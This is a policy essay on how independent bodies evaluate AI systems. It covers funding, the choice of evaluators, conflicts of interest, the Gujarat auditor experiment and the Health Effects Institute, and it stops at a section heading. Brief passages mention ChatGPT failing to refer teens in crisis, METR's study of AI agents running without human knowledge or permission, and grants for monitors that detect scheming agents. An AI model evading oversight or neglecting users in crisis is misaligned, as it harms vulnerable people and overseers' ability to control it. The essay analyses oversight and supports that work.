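# Independent institutions for measuring AI capabilities and the market effects of technology

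## What independent measurement institutions do and what independence means

The main product of an independent measurement institution is published findings about a technology or a market, and the companies it studies cannot reward or punish it for those findings. An established example is the Health Effects Institute, an American organisation that studies how air pollution affects people. Comparable bodies for artificial intelligence (AI) are mostly new. Developers, the companies that build AI systems, hold most of the evidence on what the systems can do, whom they harm, how they change markets and whether the advertising inside them works. They also gain or lose money depending on what that evidence shows.

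OpenAI made a safety claim and a sales claim about its chatbot ChatGPT within seven weeks of each other in 2026. On August 18, in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, it promised users aged 13 to 17 "stronger built-in safety protections". On October 5, it published *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), a post about new advertising formats and tools for measuring their results. A news summary of that post, *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), lists early results from OpenAI's measurement partners. Weight Watchers paid 15.3% less per customer credited to a ChatGPT ad than its paid search benchmark, and a wellness brand called Dose saw a "statistically significant lift".

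Outsiders could check part of the safety claim, because anyone can open an account. The Youth AI Safety Institute, run by the American children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. According to its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, ChatGPT in its new mode failed to point a teenager in crisis to help in more than one in four of the cases where it should have. Testers also talked openly about suicidal thoughts on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no parent got an alert. OpenAI disputed the tests, saying that much of the alert testing took place before the parent and teen accounts had finished linking, and that its own larger-scale data showed helpline information appearing more often to users under 18 (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). OpenAI holds that data internally, so parents and rival testers cannot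 see it.

The advertising claim is even harder to check. *Weight Watchers' ChatGPT Ads CPA ran 15.3% below benchmark, DV says* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the Weight Watchers figure came without the amount spent, the dates or the number of sales.

### Measurement, evaluation, audit, certification, regulation

People use these five words loosely, which causes much of the disagreement over who should do what. Measuring means using a stated procedure to quantify or describe a property, such as the share of crisis conversations in which a chatbot offers no helpline. Evaluation is broader. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for any activity that measures, characterises or analyses an AI system or the organisation that runs it. It defines an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's records, activities and technology by a qualified party,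 who then gives assurance that the organisation's statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. An auditor therefore needs statements or a standard to check against. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, likewise says that anything called an audit requires criteria for both the audit and the auditor.

Certification is a formal statement that someone or something meets a standard. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) uses the term only for people who have shown their competence, and calls the equivalent decision about an organisation accreditation. Regulation is the power to permit, forbid and penalise. The US Food and Drug Administration is regulating when it reviews a drug company's trial results and decides whether patients may have the drug, even if that decision relies heavily on measurement.

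A measurement institution measures and evaluates. It can supply the facts for an audit, but other bodies issue certificates and permits. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, describe this principle as "evidence, not verdicts". A practical reason for it is that when a measurement automatically triggers a ban, everyone who would gain or lose from the ban has a stake in the result.

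The ChatGPT dispute shows the difference. Parents can set Study Hours, during which ChatGPT gives hints instead of answers, and the testers found that a teenager can leave the mode by deleting a short prefix. OpenAI confirmed this and said it had designed the feature that way. Both sides accept the finding but disagree about what a parental control is for, which further testing can't settle. The Youth AI Safety Institute also went beyond measurement when it rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" and called on OpenAI to pause marketing it. A reader can accept the one-in-four figure and still dispute the rating.

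### The five parts of independence

A measurement institution is independent if it can choose a method, reach a finding and publish it without the measured party being able to reward or punish it for the result. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) adds a second source of pressure, the organisations that supply an evaluator's computing power, data and access to models. Independence depends on five arrangements, any of which can fail separately: who pays, who chooses the measurer, who controls access, who controls publication, and where the staff come from and go next.

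Suppose a laboratory tests how chatbots treat teenagers in crisis. An outside panel chose it for the job, it has full access and can publish freely, and its staff came from hospitals and will return to them. But the developer provides 60% of its budget through a grant that comes up for renewal every December. Even if the developer never makes a threat, the laboratory's director knows in November that a bad result would put next year's salaries at risk. The influence that comes with funding depends on whether the funder can take the money back, and Adan and colleagues built this into their scoring. They counted a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for the period it covers, but free computing credits as only partly under its control because the provider can withdraw them at its discretion.

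If a compulsory levy on the whole industry pays for testing but each developer chooses its tester from an approved list, testers who want more work will learn which results get them hired. The usual precedent is credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, although in that case the banks also paid the agencies they chose. Kalkar and colleagues recount that when a bank failed to get a top rating for its securities from one agency, it went to another that would give it.

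Michigan's auditor general, a public office with no need to please a software vendor, set out to examine the state's system for handling unemployment claims. The agency that ran the system depended on an outside developer for its data and failed to produce credible, complete and timely records, which delayed the audits that followed. Evaluators can also lack control over access, less visibly, when they write a test that someone else runs. Kenya's AI Safety Institute built tasks on fraud and phishing for an international exercise in 2025 and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and no document shows Kenya running a model. In the twelve African evaluation projects that Adan and colleagues studied, evaluators who designed a test without controlling the resources it ran on never had more than partial independence.

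A single contract clause letting the developer approve the final text can compromise publication, even if the laboratory has public funding, is appointed by an outside panel, gets every record it requests and employs staff with no ties to the industry. The published report may be accurate but omit the most important findings. The developer can also control the evaluator's notes or records. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper on evaluators who work inside a company, warns that too much of this control could undermine the assessment or its credibility.

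Staff independence is the hardest kind to write rules for. A laboratory can have independent funding, leaders appointed by outsiders, open access and freedom to publish, yet still have a lead tester who hopes to work for the developer being tested. The pool of qualified AI evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the developers' own staff, so people on both sides of a test often share friends, employers and opinions about which risks are real. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people moving from evaluators to developers or the reverse. These would address the conflict of interest created by a possible job offer but do little about shared opinions.

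Some failures of independence are easier for readers to detect than others. A laboratory that controls its own publication can tell readers which records it didn't see. Financial and career pressures can affect which odd results researchers recheck and which they accept, but this influence leaves no visible omission in the report.

### Independent and wrong, dependent and right

The five protections do not guarantee an accurate measurement, because a body that has them all can still write a poor test. A developer can run an excellent test, even if nobody believes the result. Developers also have advantages over outsiders: they see the logs, know how the product works, and can study millions of conversations where an outsider stages a few thousand. In 2024 NTIA judged companies' internal evaluations more mature and robust than independent ones, but warned that organisations may go easier on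 themselves than an outsider would.

A measurement can go wrong in three ways. Suppose a chatbot fails to show a helpline number in 10% of all conversations with a teenager in crisis. A laboratory that tests 100 such conversations will usually count between 4 and 16 failures, with the variation due to chance alone. This is sampling error, and more tests reduce it. With 10,000 conversations, the measured failure rate will usually be between 9.4% and 10.6%.

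Now suppose the laboratory writes only blunt prompts, in which the teenager names suicide outright. The chatbot misses 4% of these and 16% of conversations in which the teenager only hints at it. If real crises are split evenly between the two kinds, the chatbot misses 10% overall, but the laboratory will report about 4%. This error is bias, which pushes every repetition of the test in the same direction. Running more prompts would make the 4% figure look more reliable but wouldn't bring it closer to 10%.

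Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Suppose the laboratory repairs its prompts and correctly finds the helpline number on screen in 90 of 100 crisis conversations. In 45 of those 90, the number sits beneath a long answer and the teenager never scrolls down to it. The resulting miss rate of 10% is correct for what the chatbot displays, but it is not a valid measure of how many teenagers in crisis never saw a number, which is 55%.

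The same distinctions resolve much of the ChatGPT dispute. OpenAI's figure and the institute's figure can both be true, because they measure different things. Helpline notices may appear more often because the system recognises crises better, because more teenagers are in crisis, or because the notices now reach people who don't need them. Whatever the reason, the increase doesn't show what share of real crises the system misses. The institute's figure addresses that share, but it depends on staged conversations and on the testers' own judgement of when a referral was warranted.

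The test of parental alerts may be biased, because if OpenAI is right that linking takes several hours, every test on a fresh account is skewed toward finding no alerts. The institute did receive alerts on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, and concluded that alerts depend on accumulated history. But those accounts had also had weeks to finish linking, so either explanation fits. OpenAI or the institute could distinguish between the two by linking an account and waiting two days before sending the first worrying message. An outsider could also run this test without special access.

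The Weight Watchers number has a construct validity problem because it counts customers *credited* to an ad, some of whom would have signed up anyway. Rijo notes that this type of report can show that ChatGPT was on a customer's path to a purchase, but showing what the ad caused requires comparing people who saw it with people who didn't.

### Kinds of body

A third party is an evaluator that is neither the developer nor its customer. Groves and colleagues use a narrower definition that also excludes anyone who has a contract with the company under review, which would rule out many bodies that call themselves independent. Five kinds of third party do most of the evaluating, or could.

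University laboratories choose their own questions, and academics build careers on publishing. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models runs a broad comparison of language models. University laboratories are short of money for large tests, and help often comes from industry. OpenAI, for example, has listed its collaboration on the Stanford project among the outside research it supports, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024).

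The nonprofit evaluator has a permanent staff and a single purpose, and depends on donations. The Youth AI Safety Institute takes money from philanthropy and industry, including companies whose products it tests, and says it has complete editorial independence. Its harsh rating of ChatGPT is some evidence of that independence, but one rating can't show how it would treat a major donor.

Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have public money and enough standing to get access to developers' products before release. Their tests have found safety problems that developers then fixed, as Brundage and colleagues report. But ministers and budgets change, and public salary scales make it hard to hire people whom developers also want.

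In a jointly funded research institute, industry and government pay for the research but do not direct it. For example, the US Environmental Protection Agency and the worldwide motor vehicle industry fund the Health Effects Institute. Its research and review committees are separate from the sponsors and from each other.

Commercial auditors can hire quickly and work to a deadline, but they need repeat business. The consulting firm Accenture set up an AI evaluation practice with the developer Anthropic in September 2026. DoubleVerify, which produced the Weight Watchers figure, is developing a separate product trial with OpenAI, so it measures a firm it does business with.

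One body can also write a test that another body runs. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists four possible sources of tests: a government, a government working with contractors, outside organisations funded by grants, or the AI companies.

### Why there is too little measurement

Research findings are expensive to produce but cost almost nothing to share. Suppose a proper study of chatbots and teenagers would cost $2 million, and the result would be worth $1 to each of 10 million parents. The study would be worth five times its cost, but no parent will pay $2 million for it, and each does best to wait for someone else to pay and then read the result for free. Economists call such findings public goods because one person's use leaves no less for others, and the producer can't easily exclude people who don't pay. Markets supply too little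 of these goods. The laboratory doing the study could charge for its reports, but then most of the 10 million parents would never see them.

Only the developer has both the money for measurement and a strong reason to spend it, but it also prefers a particular result. Even in private, it may not look hard enough. Kalkar and colleagues draw on the economist Steven Shavell's 1983 analysis of safety rules, in which those who carry on a risky activity know the most about its dangers but may still spend too little on understanding them, because much of the harm and much of the benefit of finding out fall on other people.

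Brundage and colleagues are more hopeful about private demand. Insurers want data before they write a policy, and large customers want assurance before they buy. A careful developer wants proof that sets it apart from a careless one making the same promises. These buyers will fund some good work, but only on their own questions. An insurer wants to know the chance of a claim, and an advertiser wants to know whether its own money is well spent, often without sharing the answer with competitors. Nobody in that market wants to buy an estimate of how chatbots affect 14-year-olds, or wages in a trade that is losing work to them.

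The shortage gets worse when companies withhold data. Digiday observes that if AI platforms keep the data that shows how their systems influenced a purchase, "independent measurement could ultimately depend on information supplied by the companies selling the advertising". Each outsider must then bargain separately for the same records or pay full price for a poorer version of what the developer already has.

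## Deciding who pays for a measurement and who chooses the measurer

An evaluator that hopes for more work from the company it measures has a reason to shade its report, meaning to tilt the findings in the company's favour. Three quantities decide whether shading pays. B is the value of the future business that a shaded report secures, L is what the evaluator loses if someone exposes the shading, and p is the chance of exposure. An evaluator that cares only about money will shade when

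B > p × L

Suppose a laboratory would win a $300,000 contract next year by making a report more favourable than its findings justify, but would lose $2 million in business if this were exposed. At a 5% chance of exposure, the expected loss is $100,000, so the laboratory comes out ahead by distorting the report. At 20%, the expected loss is $400,000, so it does better to report honestly. The break-even point is a 15% chance of exposure.

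Taking the choice of laboratory away from the company lowers B, the laboratory's gain from a biased report, because a pleasing report no longer wins the next contract. Back-checking, in which someone else repeats a random sample of the measurements, raises p, the chance of exposure. An authority that can withdraw a laboratory's licence raises L, the laboratory's loss if it is exposed, but a heavy penalty does little if exposure is unlikely. At a 1% chance of exposure, L would have to exceed $30 million to deter the same laboratory.

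### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested these incentives on factories in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996 a court-ordered scheme had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The written rules were strict. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years running, and a false report could cost an auditor its certificate. L was therefore large, but the regulator gave the reports little more than a formal review, so p was close to zero.

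This worked badly, and audits often sold for less than a proper one cost. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Plants that disclosed what they paid reported an average of about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors evidently skipped some of the readings and reported numbers for them anyway.

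Working with the state regulator, the researchers took all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat and chose about half at random for a new system covering the 2009 and 2010 audits. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
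- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year pay depended on accuracy, as measured by the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the worst quarter 35,000.

The remaining plants served as the control group and kept the old system. Late in the second year, the colleges quietly back-checked some of them too, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual emissions.

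Auditors in the control group reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for soot and dust from boiler chimneys, but the back-checks found 59% over it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the back-check readings. The auditors seem to have picked numbers low enough to pass but high enough to avoid attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings in the control group falsely showed compliance. The researchers chose control plants for these checks partly to cover auditors who also worked under the new system, so the figure is more representative of those auditors than of the whole state.

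Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80% but did not disappear. For soot and dust, 39% of auditors' readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14% of back-check readings.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audit, average pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the control group (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings are spread). Most of the reduction was in water pollution. It came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mainly for plants many times over the limit. The average also depends heavily on a few extreme readings. Capping the top 1% of readings shrank the reduction to 0.11 standard deviations.

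### The same auditors under two sets of rules

Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules than when a plant had hired it directly. More honest firms signing up for the new system therefore can't explain the improvement. Having more money for equipment and staff alone can't explain it either, since that would have helped the firms' work in both groups.

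Duflo and colleagues cite research by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial even if they try. An auditor who doesn't notice this bias won't weigh p against L, so penalties would do little. In Gujarat, however, audit firms changed their reports when the terms of the job changed, which suggests that much of the false reporting was a choice. The most direct comparison, between each firm's readings and the back-checks of the same plants, is less certain. If the two systems did not really differ, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 12% of the time.

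The experiment cannot show which of the four parts produced the results, because every plant under the new system received all four. The researchers had too few plants to test each part separately, and some parts would probably fail alone. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would keep winning business despite the back-checks. If auditors received a higher flat fee without checks, they could keep the extra money without improving their work.

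Reported pollution under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. The timing suggests that this pay may have had an effect, but every auditor got the new terms at once, so anything else that changed that winter could have produced the same jump. Higher pay alone is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers estimate that honest work cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per audit, while average pay rose by only 21,000.

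Anyone who copies the scheme would be wise to copy all of it. The researchers estimate the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and, much more tentatively, the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300. They also warn that the back-checkers might start colluding with the auditors over a longer period.

Random assignment and back-checks would be harder to arrange for AI evaluation than they were in Gujarat. A second technician can measure the same chimney ten days later, but repeating an AI test requires the same version of the model and usually the developer's permission. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year and a separate set of colleges to check them. Brundage and colleagues describe AI evaluation as a field with a small number of specialised private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and a few government agencies. With so few evaluators to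 choose from, a developer could often guess which one would be assigned, and the back-checker would often be a rival or a friend of the first evaluator. A new measurement institution may have to help train checkers before it can assign anyone at random.

### Who pays for and chooses AI evaluators now

AI developers still do most of the published testing of their own models. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, covers 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's abilities and risks. It records who did each evaluation cited in the cards and who funded the evaluator. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. The same few outside evaluators tested models from several developers, and some received money from a developer whose models they helped evaluate. A small group of philanthropic, corporate and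 government funders supported the rest of the field, and the funding was more concentrated than would be expected by chance.

The map can include only the funding that evaluators and funders disclose, so it misses hidden ties. It also starts from documents that developers write, so it doesn't count a damaging test published by an outsider if the developer leaves that test out of the system card. The 68% doesn't measure influence, since a single outside test of whether a model can help build a weapon might matter more than ten internal tests of its arithmetic.

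Developers also choose most of the outside evaluators. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) named METR, SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and set out the company's own criteria for independence, including that an evaluator should hold no equity in the company. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz thought all four were good choices and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to make them. They may well be good choices, but an evaluator that wants to be chosen again has an incentive to please the developer.

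A law can make evaluation compulsory and still let developers hire their own auditors, as plants in Gujarat did before the experiment. Illinois' SB 315, as quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, requires large developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" of their compliance.

Developers can also reward an evaluator without hiring it. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht points out that developers decide who gets access to their models and whose results to feature in a system card. Leicht adds that they have used somewhat alarming findings to their own advantage, because a model that seems frightening also seems impressive. A harsh report is therefore weaker evidence that an evaluator is independent than it looks.

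### Payment by the developer

B is easiest to see when a developer pays the evaluator directly, because B is then the evaluator's next contract. Evaluators have tried to limit B in several ways. For example, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from an association of evaluation groups, sets minimum terms for outsiders working inside AI companies. Under these terms, developers should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment may depend on the findings.

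The rule against other business addresses an old problem. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its books, and ignored signs of fraud. B was far larger than the audit fee in that case. The ban on contingent payment is easy to enforce, but it prevents only the crudest arrangement, a contract that ties the fee to the finding. A developer can still put pressure on an assessor without such a contract if it can hire someone else next year.

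A cap on total income from developers goes further. According to *We are committed to transparency*, a policy page of the research nonprofit FAR.AI, the organisation charges for-profit developers market rates where practical, so that donors don't subsidise them, and limits their combined payments to 10% of its annual revenue. If its revenue were $10 million, losing every developer at once would cost it at most $1 million. The organisation could survive that, but the threat of losing a contract could still feel serious to a team of five whose salaries came entirely from it. An organisation adopting such a cap might therefore also want to limit the share of each team's funding that comes from developers.

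### Free access and credits

Some evaluators refuse money from AI developers but accept free use of their models. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI agents, has taken no funding from AI companies but uses what it calls "significant free tokens", model use that it would otherwise have to buy. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) promotes outside audits of AI developers. *The Launch of AVERI*, by the institute's co-founder Miles Brundage, reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered it similar credits.

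An evaluator could in principle buy its own credits, but it can't buy access to an AI model that the developer hasn't released. The developer can refuse that access next time without breaking any promise. In the formal model, future access is part of B even if no money changes hands.

METR has been unusually open about how its reliance on AI companies affects its work. In early 2026 it ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess whether AI agents inside the companies might start running without human knowledge or permission. The companies had no right to approve the final public report. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies", and that this affected the pilot's design. Any company could leave silently before approving the use of its private information.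 METR set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

METR stands by its conclusions, and most careful authors would drop a weak and marginal claim about anyone. But readers can't tell from a finished report whether its authors would also drop an equally weak claim that flattered the company. An evaluator could make this possible to check by logging every claim it cuts, with the reason, and letting an outsider inspect the log later.

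### Philanthropy

A donor with no stake in the measured company has no obvious reason to want a more favorable report. METR relies mainly on such donors. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation. According to its *Why donate?*, METR cannot accept donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies, which develop the most advanced models.

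METR's rule on donations used to be looser. In an earlier fundraising post, its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, said METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, as long as senior decision-makers gave nothing and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. She listed this among the reasons why METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". She also said METR needed so much money because people who can follow a developer's safety arguments could usually work for the developer instead, at the salaries developers pay. The stricter rule does not seem to have left METR short of money. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments over six months, though some of that may predate the rule.

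AVERI, by contrast, relies on donors, none of whom provides a majority of its funds. When it launched in January 2026, it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work, according to *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026). Its donors included current and former employees of frontier AI companies, but no executives. Brundage told Kahn that these people "know where the bodies are buried" and wanted more accountability.

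AVERI mostly studies and promotes audits instead of carrying them out, so a donor has fewer verdicts to influence. A conflict of interest is more likely to affect AVERI's view of how much auditing the world needs. One donor, the AI Underwriting Company, insures AI risks and writes standards that auditors could check compliance with. More auditing would help the company's business, whatever the audits found.

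Large philanthropic funders can also apply pressure without asking for any particular result. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists three grants in 2026 from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving to Epoch, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress. They total about $26 million, including $22.7 million in October. Researchers can guess which subjects such a funder cares about and propose those, and the subjects it ignores may go unmeasured.

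An organisation with philanthropic funding can still have ties to developers through other parts of its work. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* names OpenAI as Epoch's collaborator in developing FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, in 2024. Readers of a FrontierMath score for an OpenAI model need to know about that tie, regardless of who funded Epoch's running costs.

### A pooled fund, a levy or public money

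Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund that developers would finance without choosing who receives the money. Each company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Companies investing between $19 billion and $100 billion would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million each, which Koivula and Tlaie compare with what large American companies pay their financial auditors. A separate nonprofit would run the fund, select the assessors and pay them. Assessors would need a track record and good security, would rotate between companies after a set period, and would have a protected channel for reporting interference.

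This would recreate two of the four parts of the Gujarat package, the central pool and the outside choice of auditor, although Koivula and Tlaie do not ask for random assignment. They mention having a second person check the work, but not having a rival repeat it unannounced. Rotation alone would be a weak substitute, because Gujarat already limited an audit firm to three years at the same plant and auditors still made up numbers.

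Suppose five developers each pay $30 million into a fund and one leaves after a bad report. The assessor who wrote the report still gets paid, but the fund's managers lose a fifth of next year's budget, and the other four companies see this happen. The pressure has moved from the assessor to the managers. Pooling also does nothing about an interest that every contributor shares. For example, all five companies might dislike a study on whether chatbots in general make teenagers lonelier. Koivula and Tlaie would let philanthropists contribute too, which would help most with studies of that kind.

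A smaller pool already exists in the AI Safety Fund, which is run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that the fund gave more than $5 million to 11 recipients in one round. One recipient was Apollo Research, for work on monitors that detect scheming by AI agents. These are research grants, and it would be a bigger step for a fund to send the same organisation to inspect one of its own contributors.

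A levy would make contributions compulsory, so no developer could withdraw its funding over a result it disliked. It would have to lobby lawmakers to cut the rate, which is slower and easier for others to see. It could also lobby whoever assigns the assessors. In Gujarat, the research team made the assignments and had no reason to favour any plant. A permanent scheme would need an equally impartial office, and the industry would have a reason to try to influence who ran it.

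When public money funds a measurement, the developer doesn't pay for it and sometimes doesn't choose the test either. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started a programme that runs submitted models on the same datasets, keeps the test data out of their training and publishes the results, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). A developer can't choose a more lenient tester within the programme, but it can decline to submit a model that it expects to do badly. Pressure can still come from the government. A minister who has just promised voters a national AI industry may not welcome a report that the country's favoured AI company is unsafe.

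Mixed funding, like that of the Health Effects Institute, reduces an evaluator's dependence on any one funder, but only if the evaluator could keep operating after losing any one of them. Four funders who each provide 25% of the budget give more protection than one who provides 85% and three who provide 5% each. METR adds some public money to its donations through support from the UK AI Security Institute and a technical contract with the European AI Office.

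### The dispute over philanthropic money

Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that philanthropy doesn't separate evaluators from AI companies at all. The November 28 essay examines the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum. It says that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up and fund evaluators, and staff move freely among all three. Bak-Coleman asks how readers would feel if the companies were oil or tobacco firms and the evaluators were funded by gifts from those firms' investors. He proposes a standard that METR itself uses, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less.

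The organisations' own pages confirm that money from AI companies' staff reaches evaluators, in one case more directly than the essay's summary suggests. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that this nonprofit evaluator received 32% of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and another 6% from those of OpenAI employees. All of this money came as unrestricted donations, and none came from the companies themselves. AVERI has also accepted employees' money, but METR now refuses it, so this part of the charge does not apply equally to all evaluators.

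The claim that charities create the evaluators fits METR poorly, since it began as a project of another research nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and became independent in 2023. But charitable money does sustain the field, and much of it comes through Coefficient Giving, whose main funder is the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a commentary, estimates that about $336 million has gone to AI safety research through Coefficient Giving since 2017, or 30% to 40% of all tracked funding. These numbers are rough, but Epoch's grant list shows the same dependence in a single organisation.

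Some leaders of independent AI institutions used to work at AI companies. Brundage worked at OpenAI for seven years before co-founding AVERI. The head of Guidelight, another forum member, previously held posts at OpenAI and a philanthropic funder, according to an official biography that Bak-Coleman quotes. Bak-Coleman says the accompanying chart of these ties is incomplete and was made with extensive use of AI, so each link needs checking before anyone relies on it.

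None of this shows that a donor changed a finding. In Gujarat, the researchers could compare each auditor's reading with a second one from the same chimney. Bak-Coleman's essay doesn't have or claim such a comparison; it is about the structure and whether the public can trust it. For donors' holdings to bias a report, the donors must prefer a certain result, the evaluator must know or guess that preference, and the evaluator must risk losing their money if the result displeases them. Transluce could plausibly meet the last condition because 38% of a year's revenue is involved, although a hundred small donors acting separately would have much less power than a single donor.

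It also isn't obvious which way any bias would run. A donor who works at Anthropic may want Anthropic treated gently, or may have given the money out of fear of what AI companies are doing. The same donor might also welcome a harsh report on OpenAI. Since Transluce gets five times as much from Anthropic's employees as from OpenAI's, readers should be most careful with its comparisons of the two companies' models.

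Bak-Coleman expected evaluators to reply that some donors have moved their AI shares into charitable vehicles, or that former employees have sold theirs. Selling removes the financial tie. Moving shares to a charity stops the donor from spending the gains, but the charity still has more to give when the company's value rises, which may benefit the evaluators it supports.

In reply, people involved with the forum pointed to AEF-1, its standard for independent evaluations, which requires evaluators to publish and follow a conflict of interest policy. Transluce's disclosures are meant to meet that requirement. Its policy rules out any funding that gives the funder editorial control. According to the policy, Transluce had carried out no paid evaluations when it last updated the text. Bak-Coleman was not persuaded and published a second essay on December 3, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation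 Pt. 2* (2026). It objects, among other things, that the standard cannot deal with the hope of future access and that it lets donors keep their stakes in AI companies undisclosed.

No rule about donors can fix evaluators' dependence on developers for access, since METR's pilot shows the same pressure without any developer's money. The lack of disclosure about donors' shareholdings would be easy to fix. An evaluator could ask every large donor whether they hold shares in a company it tests, and publish the answers beside the amounts donated. Transluce already publishes the proportion of its funding that comes from each developer's employees, but that figure would not include a donation from an outside investor in Anthropic.

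## Writing the rules on conflicts of interest and publication

A measurement institution's rules have to settle who must disclose what, who must step aside, who may see a draft and who may stop publication. Disclosure is the least disruptive remedy for a conflict of interest, because the person keeps working and readers can take the conflict into account. Recusal disrupts more, because someone else has to be able to take over the work, and in AI evaluation there may be nobody else. METR has piloted risk assessments with five of the largest developers, and its website lists only 25 technical staff below its leadership.

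### The Health Effects Institute

Since 1980, the Health Effects Institute has had to satisfy both a regulator and the industry it regulates. In 1977, the US Clean Air Act began requiring vehicle makers to test the health effects of their emissions. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the companies got on badly, and each side produced research to defend its own position. In *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, a talk given while president of the institute, Greenbaum (2022) recounts how the head of the EPA and the companies' chief executives agreed to create a body whose results both sides could trust.

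The EPA and the main industry sponsors must agree on who sits on the board, but nobody affiliated with a sponsor can be a member. The board then appoints the scientific committees without asking the sponsors, so a carmaker can object to a proposed board member but not to the toxicologist who will judge a study of diesel fumes.

The Health Effects Institute's *Strategic Research Plan 2025–2030* (2025) describes how a study goes from idea to report. Sponsors and others suggest topics, and the research committee sets priorities and invites applications. Outside experts score the applications, the committee recommends the best, and the board approves them. While a study runs, the committee reads progress reports. Outside auditors also inspect any study that involves human subjects or has a high potential for use in regulation.

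A separate review committee takes over when the researchers hand in their final report. Its members did not choose or supervise the study, so they have no earlier decision to defend. Outside reviewers comment on the report, the researchers revise it, and the committee approves it for publication. The committee also writes a critique, which the institute publishes with the study. Researchers may also publish in journals, but they must give the institute a full account of every analysis they ran, including those with null results.

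The review committee can thus hold a report back until the researchers fix it. The sponsors have no part in the review.

The institute also refuses to take or recommend policy positions. Greenbaum explains that the board feared people would read any later result as support for a position the institute had already taken. An evaluator that has called on a developer to stop marketing a chatbot faces the same problem when it tests the next version. The same rule would have barred the AI Evaluator Forum from publishing its open letter calling on every frontier developer to bring evaluators in.

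### The Six Cities reanalysis

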